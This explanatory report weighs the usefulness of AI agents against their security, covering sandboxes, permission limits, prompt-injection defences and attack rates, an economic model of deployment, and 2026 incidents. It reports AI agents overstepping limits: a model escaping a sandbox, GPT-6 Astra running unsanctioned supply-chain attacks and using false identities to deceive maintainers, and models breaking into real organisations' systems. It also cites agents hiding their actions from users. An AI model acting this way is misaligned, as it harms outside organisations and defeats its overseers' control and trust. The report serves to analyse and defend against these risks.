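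Many users reduce the number of approval prompts themselves. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's study *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share had passed 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic describes this as a "steady accumulation of trust". Users who have watched the agent do ordinary jobs hundreds of times have good evidence of its everyday reliability but poor evidence of its security, since most of them have probably never seen it under attack.

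### Sandboxes

Like a permission prompt, a sandbox guards against both attacks and mistakes, but it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic now argues for relying on such fixed limits on files, networks and running programs, rather than solely on permission prompts or the model's own resistance.

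A sandbox can even increase useful work. The agent can act freely inside the sandbox, so the program has to ask for permission only when the agent tries to reach outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced sandboxing for Claude Code for this reason and reported that it cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. People may also read the remaining prompts more carefully, since attention fell with repetition in the experiment, though Anthropic has not reported a test of this.

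For self-contained jobs, such as writing code and running tests on it, adding a sandbox therefore often improves security without reducing useful work. Sandboxing reduces productivity when a job needs access to something outside the sandbox. Anthropic's engineers called it "safe but high-maintenance", because someone must configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The 84% figure measures only the interruptions avoided, not the jobs that people could not do inside the sandbox or the hours they spent setting it up.

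Loosening a sandbox so that an agent can do more useful work also makes it less secure. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with any network access can still leak whatever data it can read, and that an agent allowed to write to a project can still damage that project's code. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A sandbox that allowed connections only to the company's own servers would probably have stopped it too, but one with open internet access would have let it through.

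Sandboxes can also have flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a document describing the developer's tests of the new models, mentions that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

The invoice company could safely let its agent open attachments and extract the figures in a sandbox with no network connection. The agent could not make payments from that sandbox, because a payment has to reach the supplier's bank.

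### Narrowed permissions

Removing a permission stops both deliberate and accidental misuse of it. It also stops any work that needed the permission, and someone has to work out which permissions each job requires. There is little research on this control. Developers publish approval rates and attack rates, but a firm that removes an agent's access to the customer database rarely measures how much work it loses.

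Some of the best evidence that an agent's access can be restricted without losing useful work comes from a request inside Anthropic. An employee asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. The narrower role would have done everything the employee wanted, so the broader one added risk but no useful work. People also grant broader access than necessary because it is convenient. In June 2026, about 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule that allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad.

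An organisation can look for permissions its agent may not need by comparing those the agent holds with those it has used in the past three months. Removing the unused ones usually has little effect on useful work, although a few will be needed for rare jobs such as closing the annual accounts. To estimate how much work a remaining permission saves, the organisation can remove it for a trial period and count the hours its staff spend doing that part of the job themselves.

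The company can also narrow a permission without removing it. The invoice agent might release payments only to accounts the company has paid before, and only up to $500. If most invoices are small and come from regular suppliers, the agent still saves most of the three or four hours, and no single bad payment can lose more than $500. Limiting amounts and recipients is often a much better tradeoff than either granting the full permission or removing it.

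### Designs that keep untrusted text from steering the agent

Instead of training a model to ignore planted instructions, developers can build an agent so that outside text has no influence over which steps it takes. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known example. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts:

- a privileged model, which reads only the user's request and writes a plan from it;
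- a quarantined model, which reads the outside text and extracts information from it, but has no tools;
- an interpreter, a conventional program that carries out the plan, keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every use of a tool.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the minutes of the last meeting to the address a colleague gave in an email. The privileged model writes a plan: find the email, extract the address, and send the minutes there. Text hidden in the email can't add a step, because the model that wrote the plan never reads it. The text could still supply a false address, but the interpreter tracks that the address came from an email, and a policy can forbid sending company documents to such an address unless the user confirms it.

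Researchers have tested the CaMeL defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday office tasks and plants attacks in the data they read. AgentDojo measures the share of tasks completed and the share of attacks that succeed, so a defence that reduces useful work lowers the first score. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of useful work comparatively modest and reports that CaMeL gave much better security than three simpler defences: restricting the agent to the tools a task seems to need, marking outside text as untrusted, and repeating the user's instructions after that text.

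The loss can be large on particular jobs even when the average is modest. The design suits requests that already determine the steps, but it works badly when the agent must read something to find out what to do next, as with "deal with whatever the landlord is asking for in this email". A company whose staff mostly delegate such jobs would lose more than the benchmark average. Someone also has to write the policies, and a policy that often requires the user's confirmation has the same problems as approval prompts.

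*Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that security controls will sacrifice less useful work as models get better at planning and writing code, because they can plan more of a job before reading any outside text. It also discusses a newer problem, attacks that pass from one agent to another when several work together. Microsoft has developed a related design, FIDES, which tracks the flow of information and uses fixed rules to block planted instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

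None of these designs checks whether outside information is true. If a supplier's invoice overstates the amount due, CaMeL will extract that amount and pass it on.

### How often attacks still succeed

The more often attacks succeed against a model, the more its deployment has to rely on other security controls. Claude Fable 5.1's system card, from September 2026, reports results on a benchmark built by Gray Swan, which sells AI security testing, with government institutes and model developers. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, spread over 37 scenarios in which a successful attack would cause irreversible harm. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of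 the time against most others.

Gray Swan has since published an independent tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within fifteen attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind. Attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia, so a company's choice of model can matter more than many of the controls it adds. Some firms could improve security without losing useful work by replacing a weak model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI reported 97.13% robustness against planted instructions for GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI measures differently, so that score can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's.

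Attack success rates also depend on which attacks the testers use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives a success rate of 2.0% within fifteen attempts. In September, the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8% on an enlarged version of the same benchmark. The newer attacks were probably the main reason for the increase.

A low rate per attempt can still add up, as the example of the 95% filter showed. In general, if each of n independent attempts has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

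1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent attack attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Cutting the chance per attempt to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but a thousand attempts bring it back to about 63%, and an attacker can send a thousand emails for almost nothing.

Real attempts are not independent. The table shows how much difference this makes by comparing the formula with measured results from the two system cards, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat's report on Claude Opus 4.6. The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

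| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, attacker who adapts | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
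| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The formula overstates the danger in every row, and the overstatement grows with the number of attempts. This is partly because attacks resemble each other, like the rewordings in the collections that Help Net Security described, and partly because some jobs are much easier to attack than others. In the coding test of Opus 5, 27 of the 40 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts, while the other 13 failed at least once. A company does not know in advance which kind of job it has given its agent, so the average rate may be far too high or far too low for that job.

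The coding test is harsher than most real attacks because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't see the system they are attacking and risk being detected each time they try. When Anthropic added a filter that inspects incoming text, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.56% to 0.18%, and attacks succeeded in only 4 of the 40 scenarios.

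In Anthropic's test of agents that use a web browser, attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 environments, and none succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on. The Decoder reported this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the 129 environments were a random sample of real ones, up to about 2.3% of real environments could still be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level. The share could be higher because the sample was not random and future attackers will use new methods.

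### Whether progress removes the trade-off

Optimists expect better models and better design to end the trade-off between useful work and security, and recent results support them well. VentureBeat reports that, without added safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. Sandboxes and auto mode have let agents work with fewer interruptions and, by Anthropic's figures, have also made them safer. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people currently give them.

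Sceptics reply that the most valuable tasks need the most dangerous access. People pay assistants to act on requests from outsiders, spend money and change things that matter, and an agent doing this needs permissions an attacker would also want. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about the travel refund supports this view, because a rule strict enough to stop every false request would also block some honest ones. A better model can judge such requests more accurately, but it can't verify a claim without access to the facts.

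Organisations may also respond to safer agents by giving them more authority. The expected loss from planted instructions is roughly

number of hostile texts the agent reads × chance that each succeeds × damage from a success.

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the middle term fell by a factor of about 8.5 in the browser test. Suppose a company responds by letting its agent read three times as many web pages, including three times as many hostile ones, and control three times as much money. The product of the other two terms then grows ninefold, so the expected loss ends up slightly higher than before. The company may still be better off because the agent does much more work, but it has used the improvement to get more work done instead of reducing risk, and it faces the same choice at a larger scale.

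The most dangerous permissions in a job often add little of its value, so the sceptics' claim is too sweeping. At the invoice company, the right to release payments is the most dangerous permission but adds little to the hours saved, so the company can withhold it and keep nearly all the benefit while avoiding the worst of the risk. But an agent that repairs a failing website at three in the morning is valuable because it can change a live system while nobody is awake to approve the change. Without that permission, it can only describe the fault.

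## How much a firm should deploy: a model of the choice

The invoice company also has to decide how widely to use its agent and how much to spend on protecting it, and judging permissions one by one does not settle either question. Economists have a standard answer to the second, and a recent extension of it covers both.

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm with information to protect, such as a customer list. An attack would succeed with probability v if the firm spent nothing extra on security, and with a lower probability S(z) if it spent z. Each further dollar helps less than the one before. If L is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks, the firm's net gain from its spending is

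[v − S(z)] × L − z.

This is largest when the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

For example, let v be 40% and L be $1 million, so that the expected loss is $400,000, and let spending z dollars cut the chance of success to 0.4 ÷ (1 + z/100,000). The first $100,000 halves the expected loss to $200,000. Another $100,000 would reduce it only to about $133,000, saving about $67,000, which is less than it costs. The firm should stop at $100,000, a quarter of the original expected loss.

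Gordon and Loeb show that for two broad classes of the function S, the best amount to spend on security never exceeds 37% of the expected loss. This limit does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a case where a firm may need to spend up to 50%. Gordon and Loeb also find that a firm should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable information, since that information may cost too much to protect.

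Their firm already has its customer list and decides only how much to spend guarding it. The invoice company also decides how much work to give its agent, which determines how much an attacker could reach.

### When deployment creates the risk

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, adds this second decision. The model has five quantities:

- α, deployment: how widely the firm uses AI;
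- θ, capability: how much value the AI adds per unit of deployment;
- μ, organisational readiness: further value from trained staff and reorganised work, which adds no risk;
- λ, severity: how much damage a successful attack does, given how well the firm has separated its data and limited access to its systems;
- d, defence: spending on monitoring and on responding to attacks.

The firm chooses α and d. It takes λ as given, because separating data and narrowing access takes much longer than changing a monitoring budget. The quantities are index numbers, so α = 3 does not mean three agents. The firm's profit from deployment is

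π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d.

The first term is the value of the work. The second is the cost of reorganising the firm around AI, which grows faster than deployment. The third is the expected loss, which is the chance that an attack succeeds, α/(α + d), times the damage if it does, λαθ. The last is the cost of defence.

Without attackers, only the first two terms would matter. A little more deployment would add θ + μ − α per unit, so the firm would expand until α = θ + μ, the no-risk level.

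With attackers, the firm first works out the best defence for any given level of deployment. One more unit of defence reduces the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)². Setting this equal to one, as Gordon and Loeb's rule requires, gives

d = α(√(λθ) − 1).

If λθ is 1 or less, even the first unit of defence saves no more than it costs, so the firm spends nothing on defence. The formula for the chance of an attack then gives 1. Choi interprets this to mean that the added exposure from AI is undefended, not that the whole firm is certain to be breached.

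When λθ is above 1, the best defence reduces the chance of a successful attack to 1/√(λθ). Each unit of deployment then carries a remaining expected loss of √(λθ) and a defence bill of √(λθ) − 1. The total security cost per unit of deployment is therefore

c = λθ if λθ ≤ 1, and c = 2√(λθ) − 1 if λθ > 1.

The firm now expands deployment until α = θ + μ − c. This is c below the no-risk level, and the gap widens as either capability or severity rises. Profit at the best level of deployment is α²/2, so anything that lowers that level also lowers profit.

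### Why a better agent can mean less deployment

The table applies these formulas to two firms with the same readiness, μ = 2. The same attack does four times as much damage to the first firm as to the second.

| Severity λ | Capability θ | No-risk deployment | Security cost per unit | Best deployment | Best defence | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.53 |
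| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.125 | 2.125 | 0 | 2.26 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 24.5 |

When capability rises from 0.25 to 2, the first firm's gain per unit of deployment, before reorganisation costs, rises by 1.75. Its security cost per unit rises by 2.5, so it cuts deployment from 1.75 to 1. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. Between capabilities of 2 and 8, the gain rises by 6 and the security cost by 4, so deployment recovers to 3. Deployment is lowest where θ equals λ. The second firm never cuts back, because the paradox arises only when λ is above 1.

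The invoice company could be in the first firm's position. Its current agent types up invoices, and a successful attack on it would do limited harm. A better agent could also settle disputes with suppliers and correct payments, but only with access to contracts and bank accounts. Each office that used the better agent would save more work but could also lose more in an attack. If the possible loss grew faster than the saving, a careful company might use the better agent in only one office, even if it had used the old one in five.

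The firm could also refuse the upgrade. In the table, the first firm earns 1.53 with the weakest agent and 0.5 with the middle one, so it does better to keep the weakest. The firm gains from upgrading only once a new agent's capability exceeds about 5.2, well past the turning point at 2. Choi calls this the sandboxing trap.

Containment, meaning anything that limits how far a successful attack can spread, lowers the severity λ. If the first firm has an agent of capability 2 and cuts severity from 2 to 0.5, its best deployment rises from 1 to 3 and its profit from 0.5 to 4.5. Buying an agent four times as capable would have the same effect. Containment is therefore an investment in productivity, because it lets the firm use agents for work that was previously too risky. At the invoice company, the $500 limit on payments to known accounts would be an example.

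Spending on monitoring does not have the same effect. Choi's firm already buys the best amount of defence, so a rule forcing it to buy more would lower its profit, whereas separating its data would reduce the damage from every successful attack. Raising readiness from 2 to 4, for example by training staff, would also lift the first firm's deployment from 1 to 3, so whether containment is the better purchase depends on what each costs.

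### What the calibration shows

Choi gives λ a value for each of four industries, using 2024 figures for the average cost of a data breach from IBM, which sells security products and services. Choi sets λ to 1 at the worldwide average of $4.88 million, scales it in proportion to each industry's average cost, and again sets readiness to 2.

| Industry | Average breach cost | λ | Best deployment at θ = 0.5 | At θ = 2 | At θ = 5 | Upgrade from 0.5 to 2? |
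|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | $3.48 million | 0.71 | 2.15 | 2.62 | 4.23 | Yes |
| Industrial | $5.56 million | 1.14 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 3.22 | Yes |
| Financial services | $6.08 million | 1.25 | 1.88 | 1.84 | 3.00 | No |
| Healthcare | $9.77 million | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.68 | No |

If breach costs are a fair guide to severity, the order of the industries is informative, and firms in industries with costlier breaches should stay further below the no-risk level. The point at which the paradox begins is arbitrary, because it depends on Choi setting the average to 1. If Choi had set it to 0.4, healthcare would have come out at 0.8 and no industry would have shown the paradox. Choi acknowledges that the thresholds depend on this scaling and presents the numbers as illustrations, not as estimates of firms' AI use, so it would be a mistake to tell a bank to refuse a better agent because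 of this table.

The breach figures also cover data breaches in general. They say little about what an agent might do with a payment system.

Choi proposes a test. Among firms with weak controls, better AI should raise deployment less in high-loss industries than in others, or even reduce it, and this difference should shrink where controls are strong. If high-loss firms with weak controls steadily expanded their use of AI as it improved, the paradox would not describe them. Nobody can run this test on a large scale yet, because no dataset records how much authority firms give to AI systems of different capability.

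### Do more capable agents get more access?

The paradox depends on firms giving more capable agents more authority exposure. Choi assumes that exposure grows in proportion to capability, and presents this as a condition for the model to apply to a firm, not as a fact about all firms. A more general version sets exposure equal to θ^γ. If γ is 0, better agents get no more access than worse ones and the paradox disappears. If γ is one half, the first firm cuts deployment only until capability reaches about 0.63, instead of 2.

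The surveys that Choi cites are consistent with the assumption but don't establish it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association whose members include security vendors, found in 2026 that 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary and that 22% applied access rules consistently. IBM reported that 97% of organisations with an AI-related security incident had lacked proper access controls. These figures suggest that many firms grant too much access, but not that they grant better agents more access. A firm that gives every agent access to its whole shared drive has a high λ and a γ near zero. It should use its agents cautiously, but it has no reason to use them less when they improve.

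A more capable agent might be able to do more damage even with the same access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found some evidence of this in September 2026. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models in simulated hacking exercises. The instructions listed the systems a model was allowed to attack. In the scenario, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of every action, so no real systems were at risk.

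The researchers wrote 100 such scenarios, ran each five times, and counted how often a model turned to a supply-chain attack without being asked. Here, that meant trying to plant malicious code in public software that the target relied on. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, although the researchers tried GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Astra also created false identities to deceive the software's maintainers.

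Astra is the more capable attacker of the two newer models. The security firm Irregular tested both on finding and exploiting software flaws, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100% for Astra and 85% for Sol. The AISI scenarios offered both models the same tools, so wider access cannot explain the difference in their behaviour. If the same is true in ordinary deployments, least privilege would weaken Choi's paradox but not remove it, because damage would still grow with capability.

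Three models from one developer do not establish a trend, and they differ in training as well as in capability. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI normally uses to block it, so 29.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. Astra may also have behaved worse because it noticed signs of a simulation, which Souly and colleagues consider the main limitation. But a real case prompted the work. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people during an AISI test in July.

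In the ten scenarios where Astra had most often taken unsanctioned actions, adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to its instructions cut the number of runs with such actions from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. A firm can add such a sentence with almost no loss of useful work, though four failures in 49 runs would be far too many for an agent with access to a payment system. Asking permission was less effective. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked to take a specific action in 82% of runs and always received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It treated that reply as permission in 44% of runs.

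Other tests favour Astra. OpenAI reports that, in its own evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from a security vendor, gives figures from a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. Both sets of results can be right, because a better agent may overstep less often in routine work but more seriously when it is stuck on a hard problem and a forbidden method is available. In Choi's terms, the chance of a loss would fall while the damage from one rose. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in ordinary business use.

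A later AISI test measured what models could do when told to attack from a fixed starting point. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while Sol failed every time. All three started with a connection to the network but no login for its protected systems. The network had no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a misconfigured router gave them a better start than AISI had intended. Still, the result suggests that the same foothold is much more useful to an attacker who controls a stronger model.

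### Does loss grow in proportion to deployment?

In Choi's model, a firm that doubles both deployment and defence doubles its expected loss. In practice, firms often grant a lot of access at once. If the first agent a firm installs has the password to the whole customer database, that agent creates most of the possible loss, and a second one with the same password adds little.

In the extreme case, the expected loss is a fixed amount K if the firm deploys anything. A firm with θ = 2 and μ = 2 would then earn 8 − K by deploying at the no-risk level of 4. It should deploy at that level if K is below 8 and not at all if K is above 8. The moderate deployment that Choi's formula gives would never be best.

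Loss can also grow faster than deployment. Copies of the same agent share the same weaknesses, so a hostile text that works on one may work on hundreds. Choi finds that the paradox can be stronger in a version of the model where the chance of a successful attack grows faster than defence can offset.

A single number for deployment also leaves out the invoice company's choice of what to let the agent do. Reading invoices and releasing payments both count towards α, although releasing payments is far more dangerous. A company worried about a better agent would probably withhold the right to release payments before it removed the agent from any office. Choi notes that firms may move towards uses with less authority even while their total deployment falls.

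The model also assumes that value grows in proportion to capability. Demirer and colleagues found a gap between code written and software released, which gives reason to doubt this. If value grew only with the square root of capability while access still grew proportionally, even the low-severity firm in the earlier table would cut back. As capability rose from 2 to 8, its best deployment would fall from 2.41 to 1.83, whereas it rises from 3 to 7 when value is proportional to capability. A firm that cannot review or use what a better agent produces therefore has less reason to accept the added risk.

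### Single decisions, averages and a known severity

In Choi's model, the firm decides only once how much to deploy. Its profit can include losses that arrive years later, discounted to today's value, but the firm cannot start small, watch what happens and then expand, so the model leaves out the value of learning over time. It also leaves out competitors, though Choi recognises that a firm might adopt a better agent at a loss if its rivals had already done so.

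The formula uses expected values, so a 1% chance of losing $10 million counts the same as a certain loss of $100,000. A large bank might accept that, but the invoice company might not survive losing $10 million. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model for this reason. Choi argues that a risk-averse firm would face the paradox over a wider range of capabilities, so the formula probably overstates how much small firms with a lot at stake should deploy. The formula also leaves out harm to outsiders unless the firm has to pay for it.

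The firm also has to know the severity, λ. Gordon and Loeb take the size of the loss "as estimated by the firm", and a wrong estimate can be expensive. Suppose a firm with θ = 2 and μ = 2 believes severity is 0.5 when it is really 2. It deploys at a level of 3, buys no defence and has an expected profit of −4.5, compared with 0.5 under the right estimate. If it believes severity is 2 when it is really 0.5, it deploys at 1, spends 1 on defence and expects to earn 2 instead of 4.5. In this example, underestimating severity costs the firm 5, twice as much as overestimating it.

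Past losses may be a poor guide to λ, because attackers are improving too. Choi's model leaves out how attackers respond, and the paradox could widen if their abilities grew along with AI. The model's calibration uses breach costs from 2024. After the test on the simulated company network, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

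## Why security costs appear late

Unlike Choi's firm, which knows how much damage a successful attack would do, a real firm has to estimate the damage, often from the losses it has seen so far. The estimate will be too low if other losses have gone unnoticed.

A delayed cost is a loss that results from using an agent today but that the organisation discovers or suffers later. It differs from an unlikely cost in that it may already have happened. Suppose the invoice company's agent accepts a false change of bank details in March. The company pays a thief in March, April and May, and finds out in June, when the real supplier asks for its money. A manager who asked in May whether the agent had caused any losses would have heard that it had not. In other cases the harm itself comes later. An agent might write a weak login check for the company's website, which does no harm until an intruder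 finds it.

Delayed losses are a problem because a firm makes decisions before it knows about them. The delay itself slightly reduces the cost of a loss, since at 5% interest a firm that has to pay $100,000 in a year needs to set aside only about $95,000 today. Suppose losses occur at a steady rate and take three months to surface. A trial then shows the whole productivity gain but misses the losses from its last three months. A three-month trial shows none of the losses, a six-month trial shows half and a year-long trial shows three quarters. If the firm likes the early results and doubles its number of agents every month, it will have eight times as many agents with the same weakness by the time it learns of the first loss.

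### Break-ins that nobody noticed

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each learned that their models had broken into real organisations' systems weeks or months earlier.

An experimental internal OpenAI model was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions. It lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). After failing to get non-public data from one agency, the model hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

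The Anthropic and Google break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network to find hidden data. Irregular ran the exercises on machines that were connected to the internet by mistake. In Anthropic's most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials (passwords and access keys) and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports. Google's Gemini guessed a password at one company and entered two others with credentials it found in public code repositories, according to The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*.

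| Case (all 2026) | Break-in | Developer learned of it | Public learned of it | From break-in to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Late September | Under 8 weeks |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | 7 to 13 weeks |

Ordinary monitoring caught none of these break-ins when they happened. OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed old records only after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and Irregular alerted Google after the same attack. If that attack had been harder to notice, the other break-ins might still be unknown. The Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations* says that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything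 either.

The developers had records of what their models did, but nobody had read them closely enough. In *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, O'Neill and Ghaffary report that Anthropic conceded it could have done more to review its network logs and transcripts. The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI is now searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. Such a search is possible only if the records still exist, so a company that deletes its agents' logs after 30 days could not have reconstructed a break-in that took seven weeks to surface.

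The delay can continue after a company discovers a break-in. OpenAI waited 29 days after logging the Medicare break-in before it told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. It then wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the agent got in. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it during those weeks.

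The known extent of the damage also changed. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the Australian minister repeated this on 18 September. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), saying it should have handled its response better. Its statement, as relayed by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

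Google knew about its model's break-ins for more than seven weeks before the public did, and confirmed them only after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*. It argued that they did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised a real company's systems. Irregular told the relevant developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, and Anthropic published an account within days. A firm that judges from news reports how often agents go wrong will therefore miss incidents that nobody has found and those that a developer has decided not to publish.

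Sometimes an outsider finds the evidence first. Broadband Breakfast's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) mentions crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce, a research laboratory, reported them to the Canadian government on 28 September. Transluce said the attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but that it could not confidently link them to the company.

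These cases are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would break into anything, because the models ran without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic's and Google's had instructions to hack a target. They are better evidence about detection, because the developers employ specialists and still took months to notice. A small firm has less expertise but also much less to check. The invoice company can compare 1,000 payments a month with its suppliers' statements, which would expose a false bank account sooner than searching the agent's logs would.

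Slow discovery is also normal in computer security. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives an average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach and an average cost of $4.44 million, down from $4.88 million a year earlier. The 241-day average leaves out the slowest cases, the breaches that nobody has found. The agents' break-ins were discovered fairly quickly by comparison, but only because of an unusual search.

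### How many incidents, and how many concealed

In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article based on unnamed sources, that there had been tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These include failed attempts and tests in which OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to make the models misbehave, and most are not known to have caused real-world harm. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* restates the claim more strongly, saying that the two companies may be looking into tens of thousands of cases in which their agents breached security.

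The number of incidents is large partly because companies run so many tests. Mills's sources say that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a misbehaviour rate of 5% in 400,000 runs (figures chosen for illustration) would produce 20,000 incidents. The 100 or more organisations that OpenAI has notified are a better guide to how many outsiders its agents affected, but that figure is not a count of break-ins. At one of the four Australian agencies, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public.

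Agents can also make their actions harder to notice. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent went beyond its task) and deception (how it tried to avoid detection or hide its actions). It found elements of both in 25 cases, and in five of them the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

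These cases can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. METR chose 18 from its own tests because it found them the most interesting, took another 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and received two anonymously from companies. It says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report. But the catalogue shows why a user should not take an agent's own summary as proof of what it did, and why a programmer learns more from looking at the test results than from reading "all tests passed".

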